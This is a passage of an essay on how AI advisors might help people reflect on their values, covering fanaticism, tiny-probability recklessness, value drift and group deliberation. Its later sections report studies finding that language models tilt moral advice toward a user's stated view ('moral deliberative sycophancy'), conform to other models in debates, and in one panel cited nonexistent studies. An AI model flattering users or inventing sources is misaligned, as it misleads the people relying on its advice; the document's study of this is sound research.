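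He would delete fewer views under the narrower definition in the essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, which also requires absolute certainty and a "them" seen as evil. He would keep a mild abolitionist's views, but might delete those of an abolitionist who was certain that slavery is wrong and called slaveholders wicked.

A designer today would pass this particular test, but only because that argument is now settled. A superintelligent designer might understand more than its contemporaries, but it would still need a standard for whose interests count, and intelligence alone may not supply one.

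A mistake in a shared tree also affects everybody who uses it. If a thousand people in Bristol had reflected in separate quiet houses, perhaps three would have become abolitionists and started arguing with their neighbors, whereas none would have if they had all used the same tree. The tree might also have stopped three others from becoming violent about another cause. How good this trade is depends on how much harm a single fanatic can do, so a closed list is easier to defend for someone about to receive great power than for someone deciding about a workshop.

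A more modest list would restrict only how people treat each other. Gloor suggests that a person can subordinate her moral views to a higher-order "ethics of respect/coordination/cooperation". He compares this to politics, where Democrats and Republicans can respect the democratic process despite their different convictions. A designer could fix only this ethics and leave a person's aims open. Ruth could then end up devoted to boats, hens or strangers, so long as she didn't feel entitled to lie to people or threaten them for the sake of her cause.

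Gloor's one exception is that fighting back is usually sensible when others break the rules first. The man who hides the runaway could rightly appeal to this exception. But many fanatics also believe that the other side broke the rules first, so someone would still have to judge who is right.

### Two hundred small steps

A designer can inspect every ending only if the tree is small, and a tree of 200 questions has about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ endings. The designer then has to check the questions and the rule for combining the answers instead, but questions that look harmless individually can together produce alarming results. The clearest example involves fanaticism in the decision-theoretic sense, where a tiny chance of a vast gain outweighs a guarantee of something good.

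Suppose Ruth's money would certainly save one child. The advisor asks whether she would prefer a 90% chance of saving ten. She says yes. It then asks whether she would prefer an 81% chance of saving a hundred, and she says yes again. Each question multiplies the number of children by ten and the probability by 0.9, so after n yeses she has a 0.9ⁿ chance of saving 10ⁿ children. The expected number saved is 9ⁿ, so it grows ninefold with each yes.

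| Number of yeses | Chance of saving anyone | Children saved if it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Certain | 1 |
| 7 | 48% | 10 million |
| 22 | About 10% | 10²² |
| 44 | About 1% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 200 | About 1 in 1.4 billion | 10²⁰⁰ |

The observable universe has far fewer than 10²⁰⁰ atoms, so the later offers are unrealistic. But someone who answers on principle will have accepted them all. She has chosen not to save a child she could certainly have saved, and her choice will almost certainly benefit nobody.

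In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) tell a similar story about a dying person. God gives her a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 trades, she holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and she dies that night.

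They prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- It is reckless. For any guaranteed payoff, however good, and any probability, however tiny, some larger payoff with that tiny probability is better.
- It is timid. In some cases, no increase in the payoff, however large, can make up for a slight drop in its probability.
- It is non-transitive. A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

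If a theory isn't timid, some larger payoff always makes up for a slight drop in probability. Repeating this trade a finite number of times can take the probability from certainty to any level above zero, with each new offer better than the one before. If "better than" is transitive, the last offer is better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

Ruth could be timid by putting a ceiling on how much good an outcome can contain. If she thinks no outcome is better than saving a thousand children, the expected values of her first five offers, counting the original one, are 1, 9, 81, 729 and 656, so she says yes three times and then stops. But then saving a million children is no better than saving a thousand, which is hard to believe. It would be less crude to have value approach the ceiling gradually, but saving more lives would still eventually add almost no value.

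Beckstead and Thomas point out that the distance to the ceiling also depends on how much good the world already contains. Greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people might have only trivial value if enough wonderful things had happened in remote galaxies long ago.

She could instead ignore every outcome with a probability below some threshold. If the threshold were one in a thousand, she would stop after 65 yeses. But almost any outcome falls below the threshold if she describes it in enough detail. An even chance of ten happy years, for example, can be divided into countless slightly different decades, each very unlikely, and she can't sensibly ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem by ignoring only the best and worst ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. They still find the revised view implausible because it is so timid.

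The step-by-step method also works against timid people. A timid person might have a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives and refuse to exchange it for a 9.9% chance of saving any number, however large. Her first offer is a 9.9% chance of saving 10,000 and a 0.1% chance of saving 999. This looks clearly better, since the only loss is a 0.1% chance that one fewer person is saved. The next offer is a 9.9% chance of saving 100,000 and a 0.1% chance of saving 998. After she accepts a thousand such offers, the 0.1% chance saves nobody, and she has made the exchange she refused.

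Wilkinson accepts the reckless conclusion. His main example is a donor with $2,000 who can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or pay for research with a minuscule chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. He thinks most people's revulsion at the second choice is poor evidence against it, because intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. He cites a study in which many respondents rated an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm as no worse than one with no risk. In another, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-a-hundred chance of being a false positive as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance.

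One objection is that a person lives only once and will almost certainly lose such a bet. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, so if they share a policy of taking even these bets, some will eventually succeed. This reply depends on a great many people taking the bets. If everyone alive made one independent bet at odds of 1 in 1.4 billion, about six would win. At odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰, there would almost certainly never be a winner on Earth, although Wilkinson adds that the universe plausibly contains infinitely many decision-makers.

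Wilkinson admits that the step-by-step argument alone needn't convince anyone, because a reader may find it easier to refuse one trade than to accept the final offer. He relies more on other arguments, including one that people who avoid fanaticism must let their choices depend on remote events they can't affect, such as those in ancient Egypt. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, examines an argument of this kind from Wilkinson and one from Beckstead and Thomas, and finds neither persuasive as it stands. The general principles behind them conflict with fanaticism, though restricted versions support it. So experts haven't settled on an answer that a designer could build into a procedure.

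Being unsure about her values doesn't protect Ruth from recklessness either. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if she handles that uncertainty by maximizing expected utility, any credence in a reckless theory makes her reckless too. A tree that weighted each theory by her credence in it would therefore give the result that the most reckless theory favors.

None of this is fanaticism in the ordinary sense, since a reckless donor can be civil. But this recklessness can lead to ordinary fanaticism if the tree puts promises and honesty on the same scale as lives saved. Someone who would give up a guaranteed rescue for one chance in 1.4 billion would presumably also lie for that chance.

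The designer could catch much of this by adding one question that asks Ruth to compare the first offer with the last. If she preferred the certain rescue, she would have to choose between taking back one of her yeses and giving up transitivity. In the quiet house, she could talk herself through the same 200 steps, but she could also look back at where she started, which she can't do in the basic form of the tree.

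### A chain of improvements

A chain of attractive steps doesn't need any numbers. Armstrong (2013), in *Mahatma Armstrong*, imagines what might happen if he kept becoming the person he wanted to be:

1. Armstrong wants to be more altruistic and to value other people more.
2. His successor makes himself perfectly altruistic toward humans, and more altruistic toward animals.
3. The next one sees no good reason to rank humans above animals, and decides to care equally about all sentient creatures.
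4. Sentience has no clear boundary, so the fourth includes all living things.
5. Life has no clear boundary either, so the fifth decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty.
6. There may be beauty in anything, so the sixth values everything.
7. Animals eat each other and damage valuable rocks. The seventh decides to destroy all life and preserve the remaining objects in a world where nothing changes.

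Armstrong was objecting to coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's plan to have a machine do the reflecting. He says only that his values could drift like this, not that they would, and he wants his present values to take precedence if they conflict badly with later ones. He doesn't think he should accept the seventh Armstrong's values just because that Armstrong started out as him, since torture could also make him accept any values without making them his.

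Several readers replied that the individual steps are bad. Even if the boundary of sentience is vague, a bacterium need not be as sentient as a dog, and deciding to value "all worthwhile things" doesn't determine which things are worthwhile. One reader argued that a wiser Armstrong should get better at spotting such mistakes, so the chain would break early. Armstrong told another critic to substitute their own example.

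Yudkowsky imagined showing the AI this chain as an example of what to avoid, and the AI asking him to identify the first forbidden step and the general rule against it. Another reader continued the joke by having the human admit that he isn't smart enough to answer and ask the AI to make him smarter. The AI then asks for a general rule about which ways of doing that are safe.

Gloor also replied, agreeing that such a result would mean something had gone wrong. But he based this judgment on the reasoning in the steps, and he thought the first Armstrong should have no vote on the conclusion before going through all the arguments. The post reminded him of a white man in the eighteenth century who refuses rights to black people because he thinks, perhaps correctly, that the same reasons would soon give rights to women.

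Giving the conclusion no weight at all seems too strict, though. A proof that ends in 1 = 2 contains a mistake even if nobody can find it, and a plan to destroy all life is about as clear a sign of a mistake as ethics can offer. But the man in Gloor's example was probably just as sure that rights for women were absurd. A shocking conclusion is therefore a good reason to recheck the reasoning, but not to forbid anyone from following it.

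One commenter on Armstrong's post suggested a practical rule. Before changing a person's values, the machine would predict where all the later changes would lead, and it would make no change if the person found the end result objectionable. This is safe in one sense, but as the commenter noticed, a committed racist would remain a racist forever. The proposed compromise was to allow two or three steps and let the person raise the limit later. With three steps, Armstrong would end up caring equally about all sentient creatures, which many people would find demanding but sane. But the limit restricts good changes as much as bad ones. With only one step, the man in the eighteenth century might accept the abolition of slavery and never get as far as women's rights.

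Coherent extrapolated volition has another safeguard. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, it requires most people's results to agree. If only one person's chain ended in a world of rocks, the procedure wouldn't act on that result. This doesn't help if nearly everyone makes the same mistake.

Armstrong proposed a useful check, which is to count the endings a procedure can reach. If trillions of different starting points lead to only a thousand endings, he suspects that the procedure is determining people's values for them. Another reader answered that perhaps it is leading them to discover an objective morality. In Freivogel's simulations of reflective equilibrium, many starting positions also led to few outlooks, apparently mainly because the method favors systematic theories. By this measure, the decision tree is the most suspect procedure, since Ruth's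 has only eight endings for all its users, or six after the advisor deletes the two it dislikes.

### What rules do to group discussion

No experiment has tested whether people who go through anything like these procedures become fanatics. The closest evidence comes from studies of political discussion groups, because researchers can change the groups' rules and measure whether opinions become more extreme.

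For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie brought together 63 Colorado citizens in groups from either Boulder, which is mostly liberal, or Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. Every group discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Afterwards the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) reports that even anonymous statements of opinion became more extreme and more alike, which suggests that people weren't just going along with the group in public.

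Part of the explanation is probably that the group hears more arguments for the majority's side. If five out of six people favor civil unions and each gives two arguments for their side, the group hears ten arguments in favor and two against. Opinions can then shift without anyone lying or bullying. Ruth should take this seriously if she brings friends to the quiet house, and especially if she fills it with copies of herself, since they would be about as like-minded as a group could be.

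Two experiments in Finland suggest that fairly light rules can prevent the shift. In the first, published in 2015, Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä had people discuss immigration either with others who shared their general view or in mixed groups. All the groups had facilitators and discussion rules. The like-minded groups did not move further apart, and people who were wary of immigration became more tolerant even when they talked only with each other. Since every group had the rules, this experiment couldn't show whether the rules were responsible.

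In a 2019 study, Kim Strandberg, Staffan Himmelroos and Grönlund had like-minded groups discuss the status of the Swedish language in Finland. Groups that talked freely became more extreme, while groups with a facilitator and rules did not. The rules covered only how people talked, so the designer didn't have to decide beforehand which opinions were acceptable. This is probably the most encouraging finding available for someone who fears extreme results but distrusts closed lists, though it comes from one short discussion of one issue.

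A deliberative poll adds more structure. The organizers recruit a sample of the public, give everyone balanced briefing materials, put them in mixed groups with moderators, and let them question experts. They survey participants' opinions before and after. In a poll that Colorado Politics (2026) describes, Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on 22 of 26 "extreme partisan" proposals, 19 of them by a statistically significant amount. One proposal was a government-funded bond for every newborn that would gain value until the child turned 18. Support among Democrats fell from 62% to 21% after they learned more about the cost.

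A deliberative poll changes who people talk with, what information they have and what rules they follow all at once, so its results don't show which of these mattered. The effect on the bond proposal seems to have come largely from information, which Ruth could get from her advisor without a moderator. But whoever writes the briefing has some of a tree designer's power over the result. If the organizers had given people only the costs, support might have dropped similarly for a program worth paying for.

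None of these studies measured fanaticism. An opinion is extreme if it lies near the end of a scale, and which opinions lie there changes over time. The liberal groups in Boulder became more supportive of civil unions, a position that has since become ordinary, and same-sex couples have been able to marry throughout the United States since 2015. A designer who had treated movement toward the end of the scale as a warning sign would have repeated the Bristol designer's mistake. People can also be fanatical about a moderate opinion, for example if they want to jail everyone who disagrees with it.

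The loss of variety inside the Colorado groups may be more worrying than the shift, because people who rarely hear disagreement get little practice tolerating it. A better experiment would ask participants, before and after the discussion, whether their opponents should be free to campaign and whether they would spread a false story to defeat them. It could also ask them to state the opposing view in terms its supporters would accept. If free discussion made people's opinions more extreme without changing these answers, there would be much less reason to interfere with it.

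### One moral truth or several defensible views

Gloor thinks that belief in a single moral truth makes fanaticism more likely. A realist who is convinced of some moral theory can regard everyone who rejects it as mistaken, and can then easily conclude that underhanded tactics against them are justified. Someone who believes that several views are defensible can be just as devoted to her own, but she can't conclude that everyone who disagrees with her has the facts wrong.

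A realist can reply that respect for other people may be part of the moral truth. If it is, the fanatic is mistaken about something that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, whereas an anti-realist can condemn him only from a point of view he may not share. The realist can also say that believing there is a moral truth is different from being sure she has found it, and that disagreement from thoughtful people gives her a reason to doubt herself.

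Gloor's own view weakens that reason for doubt, since he thinks such disagreement needn't trouble an anti-realist. His position therefore removes one excuse for fanaticism but also one possible restraint on it, and it is hard to say which matters more without evidence about actual people.

Certainty looks more dangerous than either moral realism or anti-realism. A realist who is 60% confident in her view has good reason to keep listening, while an anti-realist can be completely certain that his cause deserves any sacrifice from anybody. That fits the definition of fanaticism in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, which mentions certainty and contempt for outsiders but doesn't require any belief about the nature of morality. Certainty also does more harm the longer its effects last. Fanatics so far have died, lost power or changed their minds. If one of them precisely specified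 his values to a machine powerful enough to carry them out, the machine might continue after any of those things happened.

To test for fanaticism, a designer could end any procedure, however open, by asking whether a decent, well-informed person could reject the user's conclusion. Realists and anti-realists can both answer yes, and an advisor might reasonably ask anyone who says no to spend more time with the other side. But the advisor shouldn't treat a no as proof of fanaticism, because the abolitionist in Bristol might well have said no about slavery, as would most people today.

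## Can the advisor leave the result to the person?

An advisor that tells Ruth to spend more time with the other side is already steering her. In the decision tree, it writes every question she sees. In the quiet house, it mainly answers her questions, but she may depend on it for most of what she learns there. With either procedure, she needs an advisor that can help her without deciding for her.

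### Five routes of influence

An advisor can influence Ruth through the topics it raises, their order, its wording, the arguments it finds, and how readily it agrees with what she has already said. It can be fair in some of these ways and not in others. For example, it could word everything fairly but never mention hens, or cover every topic but always bring up the sick child last, just before she decides. If she says she is leaning toward the workshop, it could start finding true reasons to choose it.

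| Route | What Ruth can see in the quiet house | What Ruth can see in the decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | What the advisor raises, but not what it leaves out; she can add her own | The questions on her path, but not the other paths or the omissions |
| Order | The order, which she can change | The order, which she can't change |
| Wording | The words, and other versions if she asks | One version |
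| Arguments found | What the advisor reports, but not how it searched | Only what the designer put in the questions |
| Agreement with her | Very little, because she doesn't know what it would have told someone who leaned the other way | Nothing to see in a fixed tree; in an adaptive one, her answers affect later questions by a rule she can't see |

A fixed tree has an advantage in the last row. The designer wrote the questions before Ruth said anything, so nobody can adjust them to please her. In the quiet house she can see more of the other routes, but seeing an influence doesn't protect her from it. The philosophers whom Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested could see which case came first, and the order still affected their verdicts.

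### Why an advisor needs a method

*The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* asks for value-neutral advice only as far as that is possible. Gloor adds this qualification because he thinks nobody can do philosophy without some method, so the advisor must already accept certain views about how to do it. Even a well-meaning advisor has what he calls "free parameters" in its reasoning, which affect its guidance and its choice of words.

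Suppose Ruth says that several thoughtful friends see nothing wrong with caged hens, and asks whether she should be less sure of her own view. An advisor that leaned toward moral realism would say yes, and one that shared Gloor's anti-realism would say no. Either advisor could explain both answers and let her choose, but it would still have to decide which to explain first and how strongly to argue for each.

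An advisor that only asks questions has the same problem. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) doubts that any questioner could be completely open about values, since something has to determine which questions and objections it raises. Lang also concludes that letting each user choose the advisor's method is self-defeating. Say Ruth tells her advisor to accept a change in her values only if she can give a reason for it. Later she wants to drop this rule because she now thinks a strong feeling is enough. The advisor has to judge her request by the old rule, and if it approves, it gives up the standard it used to make that decision.

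This may be less of a paradox than Lang thinks. A country can validly use its constitution's amendment procedure to change that same procedure. But somebody has to write the first version, and an advisor can't help Ruth write hers unless the advisor already has a method.

The advisor therefore can't be completely neutral. A more realistic standard is that Ruth can find out how it influenced her, and that its advice doesn't depend on things she would consider irrelevant, such as which argument she mentioned last.

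### When a loyal advisor isn't enough

AI researchers call a system aligned when it reliably tries to do what the people it serves want. Wei Dai thinks that people with aligned advisors might still reflect badly, and that bad reflection by some or all of humanity could be catastrophic. If Ruth asked a loyal advisor only for arguments on one side, it would find them and then help her act on her conclusion, even if hearing only that side had led her to a mistake.

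Dai also thinks that many people who work on AI alignment wrongly believe they have solved metaethics, the question of what moral claims are and what could make them true. If they build an advisor on a mistaken answer, he expects the advisor to make bad reflection more likely. One anti-realist who discussed this with him also expected personal reflection with aligned AIs to go poorly, both for the people doing it and for humanity. So someone can share the worry without believing there is a moral truth that people might miss. Gloor adds that an AI assistant may mistakenly think it knows a person's values better than she does.

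The usual reply is that human advisors steer people too. Gloor notes that friends, loved ones and expert philosophers also frame what they say. Lang points out that advertisers, political campaigns and families nudge people every day, and that an advisor with no influence would be useless. That is fair, and the people who taught Ruth to restore boats have probably shaped her values more than any machine has.

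Different people are influenced by different friends. But if a hundred million people reflected with the same advisor, a slant too slight for any of them to notice could push them all in one direction. Lang expects that having many separate, personalized advisors would reduce this risk, which it would if their faults differed. He also concedes that people tend to defer to machines more than they should, perhaps even about their own values. Someone who believes what an advisor tells her about herself may make it true by acting on it.

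### How steady the advice is

*Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models give the same moral advice when only irrelevant details change. It used 200 dilemmas with no obvious right answer, half from everyday life and half about what an AI agent should do. Each came with one consideration for an action and one against it.

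A scripted user described the dilemma, mentioned both considerations and asked what to do. The researchers varied the order of the considerations and whether the user gave them in one message or two. In some conversations the user first said which way they leaned. In others the user later added a relevant fact or talked about the weather. The researchers ran 48,000 conversations in total, using four models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. One of the four, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also scored all the advice from −1 for "definitely do not do it" to 1 for "definitely do it". On a sample, its scores exactly matched those of human raters 86% of the time, while two human raters matched each other 94% of the time.

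Reversing the order of the considerations reversed the advice for or against the action in 13–22% of cases, depending on the model. All four models gave extra weight to whichever consideration came last. The order significantly changed the average scores only when the user gave the considerations in separate messages. Using two messages instead of one also reversed the advice in 10–24% of cases.

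The user's stated opinion had a smaller effect on average. GPT-5.4 Pro and two Gemini models moved toward it by 0.04 to 0.13 points, or 2–6.5% of the scale's length, although the shift on a single dilemma could be as large as 1.5 points. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no significant shift. Once the user had stated a view, models were also more likely to use language that justified it. Tennant and colleagues call this "moral deliberative sycophancy", meaning a model adjusts its reasons as well as its verdict to suit the user. If Ruth's advisor does this, she can't tell from the quality of its arguments whether it is merely agreeing with her.

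The models did well in other respects. Talk about the weather didn't affect their advice, while relevant new facts changed it by as much as 0.66 points. For example, a model might urge someone to expose a resort's unethical practices, and then learn that she has no internet connection and leaves in two hours. Claude responded least to such facts, and on the dilemmas about AI agents, new reasons in favor of acting changed its advice by only 0.15 points. Claude also best resisted the user's opinion, but some of that resistance may come from a general tendency not to change its advice.

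Part of the order effect has innocent explanations. The dilemmas were hard, and a small change can reverse advice that was nearly balanced. Some reversals may be due to chance, because the researchers couldn't repeat the conversations many times, but chance wouldn't produce such a regular tilt toward the last consideration. Order can also carry information. If Ruth mentions the workshop only at the end, she may have been working up to what troubles her most. But a good advisor would ask her about that instead of quietly giving the workshop more weight.

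Suppose Ruth asks for advice on ten questions this hard, and each has a 13–22% chance of getting a different answer if she presents the considerations in the opposite order. If the chances are independent, there is a 75–92% chance that at least one answer would change (1 − 0.87¹⁰ and 1 − 0.78¹⁰), and she wouldn't know which. In the quiet house she chooses the order, so she would unintentionally influence her advisor's answers, which would then influence her.

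The conversations were short and scripted, and newer models may be steadier. But the four models came from three companies and still leaned the same way on order, which counts against Lang's hope that many separate advisors would cancel out each other's influence.

Debate between advisors may not remove the problem either. In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had three older models judge 1,000 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose stories that most divided the forum's commenters. In one format, the models gave their verdicts at the same time, read each other's explanations, and could revise for up to four rounds. In the other, they took turns, so later models had read the earlier verdicts.

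When GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered at the same time, they initially disagreed on 464 stories and later agreed on 290 of them. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only six debates, so in at least 284 of the 290 agreements only Gemini changed its verdict, despite instructions not to do so just to reach consensus. In debates between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, Claude changed its verdict 28% of the time and GPT-4.1 3% of the time.

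Across both formats, however, Sachdeva and van Nuenen found that GPT-4.1 and Gemini conformed much more than Claude to the verdicts of others, and that speaking order strongly affected them. GPT-4.1 seems to have been easy to influence before it committed to a verdict and hard to move afterward. If three advisors give Ruth a unanimous answer after a debate, two of them may just have conformed to the third. She would learn more from the verdicts they gave before reading each other's.

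### What people do with moral advice

An advisor's slant matters less if people weigh its reasons for themselves than if they defer, accepting a conclusion because the advisor recommends it. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three experiments in the United Kingdom that tested whether people weigh the reasons or defer. The dilemmas were about everyday selfishness. In one, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds an online buyer who would pay $300.

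In the first experiment, 189 people read advice that favored either the selfish or the generous option. The researchers had generated all of it with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, but told some participants that it came from a man with a doctorate in philosophy. Judgments differed by roughly 13 to 15 points on a 100-point scale depending on which advice people read. Participants considered the philosopher more reliable than the AI, but the advice was no more persuasive when it was attributed to him.

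In the second experiment, 490 people had a chance to judge the advisor first. Half of them used a version the researchers had instructed to be useless. Asked about teammates who don't do their share, it suggested daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. People rated this version far lower than the good one. But when it then gave sensible-looking advice about a dilemma, it changed their judgments about as much as the good version did.

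In the third experiment, all 663 people received advice to choose the selfish option, with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200. Advice without reasons moved people about 7 points toward the selfish option, and adding good reasons made it no more persuasive. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way. These findings seem to count against one possible explanation of the earlier results, that people ignore the source and judge the reasons. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and, if nothing looks wrong, defer to it.

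That is probably right for many participants, but the experiment doesn't prove it. The advice "without reasons" restated the dilemma, including the offer of $300, which is the main reason to sell to the stranger. People may have noticed that reason again and weighed it themselves. A harder test would use a dilemma where few people would think of the best reason, and measure whether leaving it out made the advice less persuasive.

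In a University of Regensburg dissertation, Wolff also found that advice from an AI and from a human had similar influence in nine dilemmas about sacrificing someone to help others. Advice to follow moral rules made people more likely to do so, while advice to pursue the best outcome had little effect, so an advisor's influence apparently depended on what it recommended.

Deference is especially risky with an advisor that tends to agree. Suppose Ruth is torn between two conclusions, leans slightly toward one, and has an advisor that can tell with 80% accuracy which of them she would reach after years of thought. If the advisor is honest and agrees with her, she should be about 80% confident. But suppose that half the time it ignores its own judgment and agrees just to please her. It will then agree 90% of the time when she is right and 60% of the time when she is wrong, so its agreement should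 make her only 60% confident. Its disagreement is still as informative as an honest advisor's, because it disagrees only when that is its own judgment, so Ruth should give its objections more weight than its agreement.

### Four proposed designs

Several groups have suggested ways to make an advisor less likely to take over. They put the structure in different places.

*Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CONSIDER, a tool for disputes, such as those over abortion or immigration, where people's identities are at stake and there may be no middle ground. It is the most structured of these designs, and its Oxford developers chose the structure. The user picks a topic from a prepared list and narrows it to something concrete. An AI agent asks what she believes, why, and how strongly, then writes a summary for her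 to correct. A second agent uses the summary to write an opposing set of values, including non-negotiable commitments. A third agent argues with her from that position. Other agents then analyze the conversation, including how much humility she showed.

Fixing the opposing position in advance is a sensible defense against sycophancy, because it makes the opponent less likely to give in when the user pushes back. But the user's own summary still determines which position the opponent defends. If Ruth says that her work matters more than strangers do, the opponent will presumably defend strangers, and nobody will speak for the hens. The humility score is also questionable, because an abolitionist in Bristol who refused to grant that slaveholders might have a point would have scored badly.

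Sixteen experts tried CONSIDER in February 2026 and helped identify its risks. Users might come to rely on the system to form their moral beliefs and adopt its vocabulary without noticing. The opposing views might come from a narrow range, and the argument might harden people's opinions. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues say that controlled experiments are still needed to show whether CONSIDER clarifies anyone's values.

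Lang's proposal, "co-reasoning", lets the user choose the topics but gives the advisor a procedure for handling changes of mind. The advisor keeps one model of the person as she is and another of who she wants to become. When she disowns a value, it tries to work out whether its model was wrong, she has really changed, or she is making excuses. Suppose Ruth says in March that she wants to be someone who gives, and in June, a day after seeing the perfect workshop, says that charity asks too much of people. The advisor would ask whether other commitments had ever felt too demanding and what makes this one different. It can't overrule her, but it can decline to update its model until she explains herself.

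The advisor begins by siding with the values a person has endorsed after deliberation. Lang allows exceptions because of cases like Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing he is doing wrong. Still, whoever builds the advisor has to choose a theory of how values change and what counts as an excuse. Changing a value also carries a heavier burden of proof than keeping it. In response to a similar worry, Lang says the advisor would also confront people with gaps between their values and their behavior, but a contented slaveholder may have no such gap. The proposal is philosophical, and nobody has yet tested it on users.

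ADEPT, another Oxford project, replaces the single advisor with a panel. In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) gave language models roles with fixed outlooks, such as a consequentialist, who judges policies by their results, and a disability-rights advocate. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics*, the panel makes opening statements, exchanges rebuttals, and votes in secret. The designer fixes these three rounds and the options, and anyone can edit the text files that describe the roles.

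The test case was how to allocate scarce ventilators. Zohny ran two panels that shared four members. The other two seats went to a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist in the first panel, and to a Kantian and a legal specialist in the second. Both panels voted 4–2 for the same policy, which ranks patients by prognosis and settles ties with a weighted lottery, but the coalitions differed. In the second panel, after the legal specialist raised the risk of breaking the law, the intensive-care nurse and the consequentialist supported the lottery, which they had opposed in the first. The virtue ethicist switched from support to opposition.

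Zohny takes this as evidence that a panel's membership can change the outcome of a debate even when the facts stay the same. It probably can, but with only one debate per panel, some of the difference could be due to chance. Running the same panel ten times would show how much the votes vary when the membership doesn't change. Some of the personas also cited studies that don't exist. Nobody in the test was trying to work out their own values, so it doesn't show whether a panel would leave Ruth freer than a single advisor would.

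The research group Forethought has suggested "reflection scaffolding" as one of several AI tools it calls angels on the shoulder. The suggestion is part of a series that began with *Design sketches for a more sensible world* by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2026) and offers ideas for others to develop. Forethought's *Strategic awareness tools design sketches*, which covers a different set of tools, calls the technologies "(overly-)specific" and invites people to build them. Whoever built the scaffolding would therefore decide much of its structure, and a sketch can't show how users would respond. One commenter in the forum thread *Forethought on AI for wisdom* preferred to reflect alone and with trusted people, and disliked the idea of a technology company controlling such a tool, but was still open to trying one.

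### Checking the advisor

Ruth could consult several advisors with different commitments, say one that leans toward moral realism and one that doesn't. This would help her find arguments that one of them missed and see where her conclusion depends on an advisor's method. It works best if the advisors answer separately before they talk to each other. Comparing their answers wouldn't reveal a fault they all share, such as giving extra weight to whatever comes last. Three advisors who each had a 30% chance of overlooking an important argument would all overlook it 2.7% of the time if their failures were independent, but 30% of the time if they always failed together. Ruth might also pick advisors she already agrees with.

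Publishing the questions would let strangers look for slanted wording and missing topics. If the designer also published the rule that turns answers into categories, those strangers could discover that Ruth's answer about promises sometimes makes no difference. But readers tend to miss what the designer missed. Most merchants in Bristol in 1750, for example, would have found nothing wrong with a tree that ignored slaves. The quiet house has no fixed list of questions, so the designer can publish only the advisor's instructions, as CONSIDER's developers have done with their prompts. Readers can't fully predict the advice from those instructions, since Tennant's results show that a model with unchanged instructions can give opposite advice when a user reverses the order of two sentences.

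Ruth could detect that kind of instability by repeating the conversation with the considerations in a different order. But five considerations have 120 possible orders and ten have more than 3.6 million, so she could try only a sample. An easier precaution is to give the advisor all the considerations in one message, since order had no significant effect on average in Tennant's single-message conversations. She could also start two fresh conversations, say in one that she leans toward the workshop and in the other that she leans toward malaria nets, and compare the advice. These checks test the advisor much better than they test Ruth, because she can't forget what she has already read.

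Reruns can't reveal a slant that is present every time. Tennant and colleagues deliberately measured consistency, not whether the advice was right, so an advisor that always told people to buy boats would pass all their tests for irrelevant influences.

A record of the conversation would show Ruth who first mentioned a value and when the advisor's words replaced her own. The record would be more useful if she wrote down her opinions before the first conversation, as the users of Reflecti-Mate did. It can't reveal arguments that the advisor never mentioned, and it may not show why the advisor said what it did, because the reasons a language model gives can differ from the process that produced its answer. A year of conversation would also be too long to reread, and if she asked another advisor to summarize it, that advisor would choose what to leave out. She could at least reread the conversations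 from the days when she changed her mind and check whether she can still defend each change without the advisor's help.
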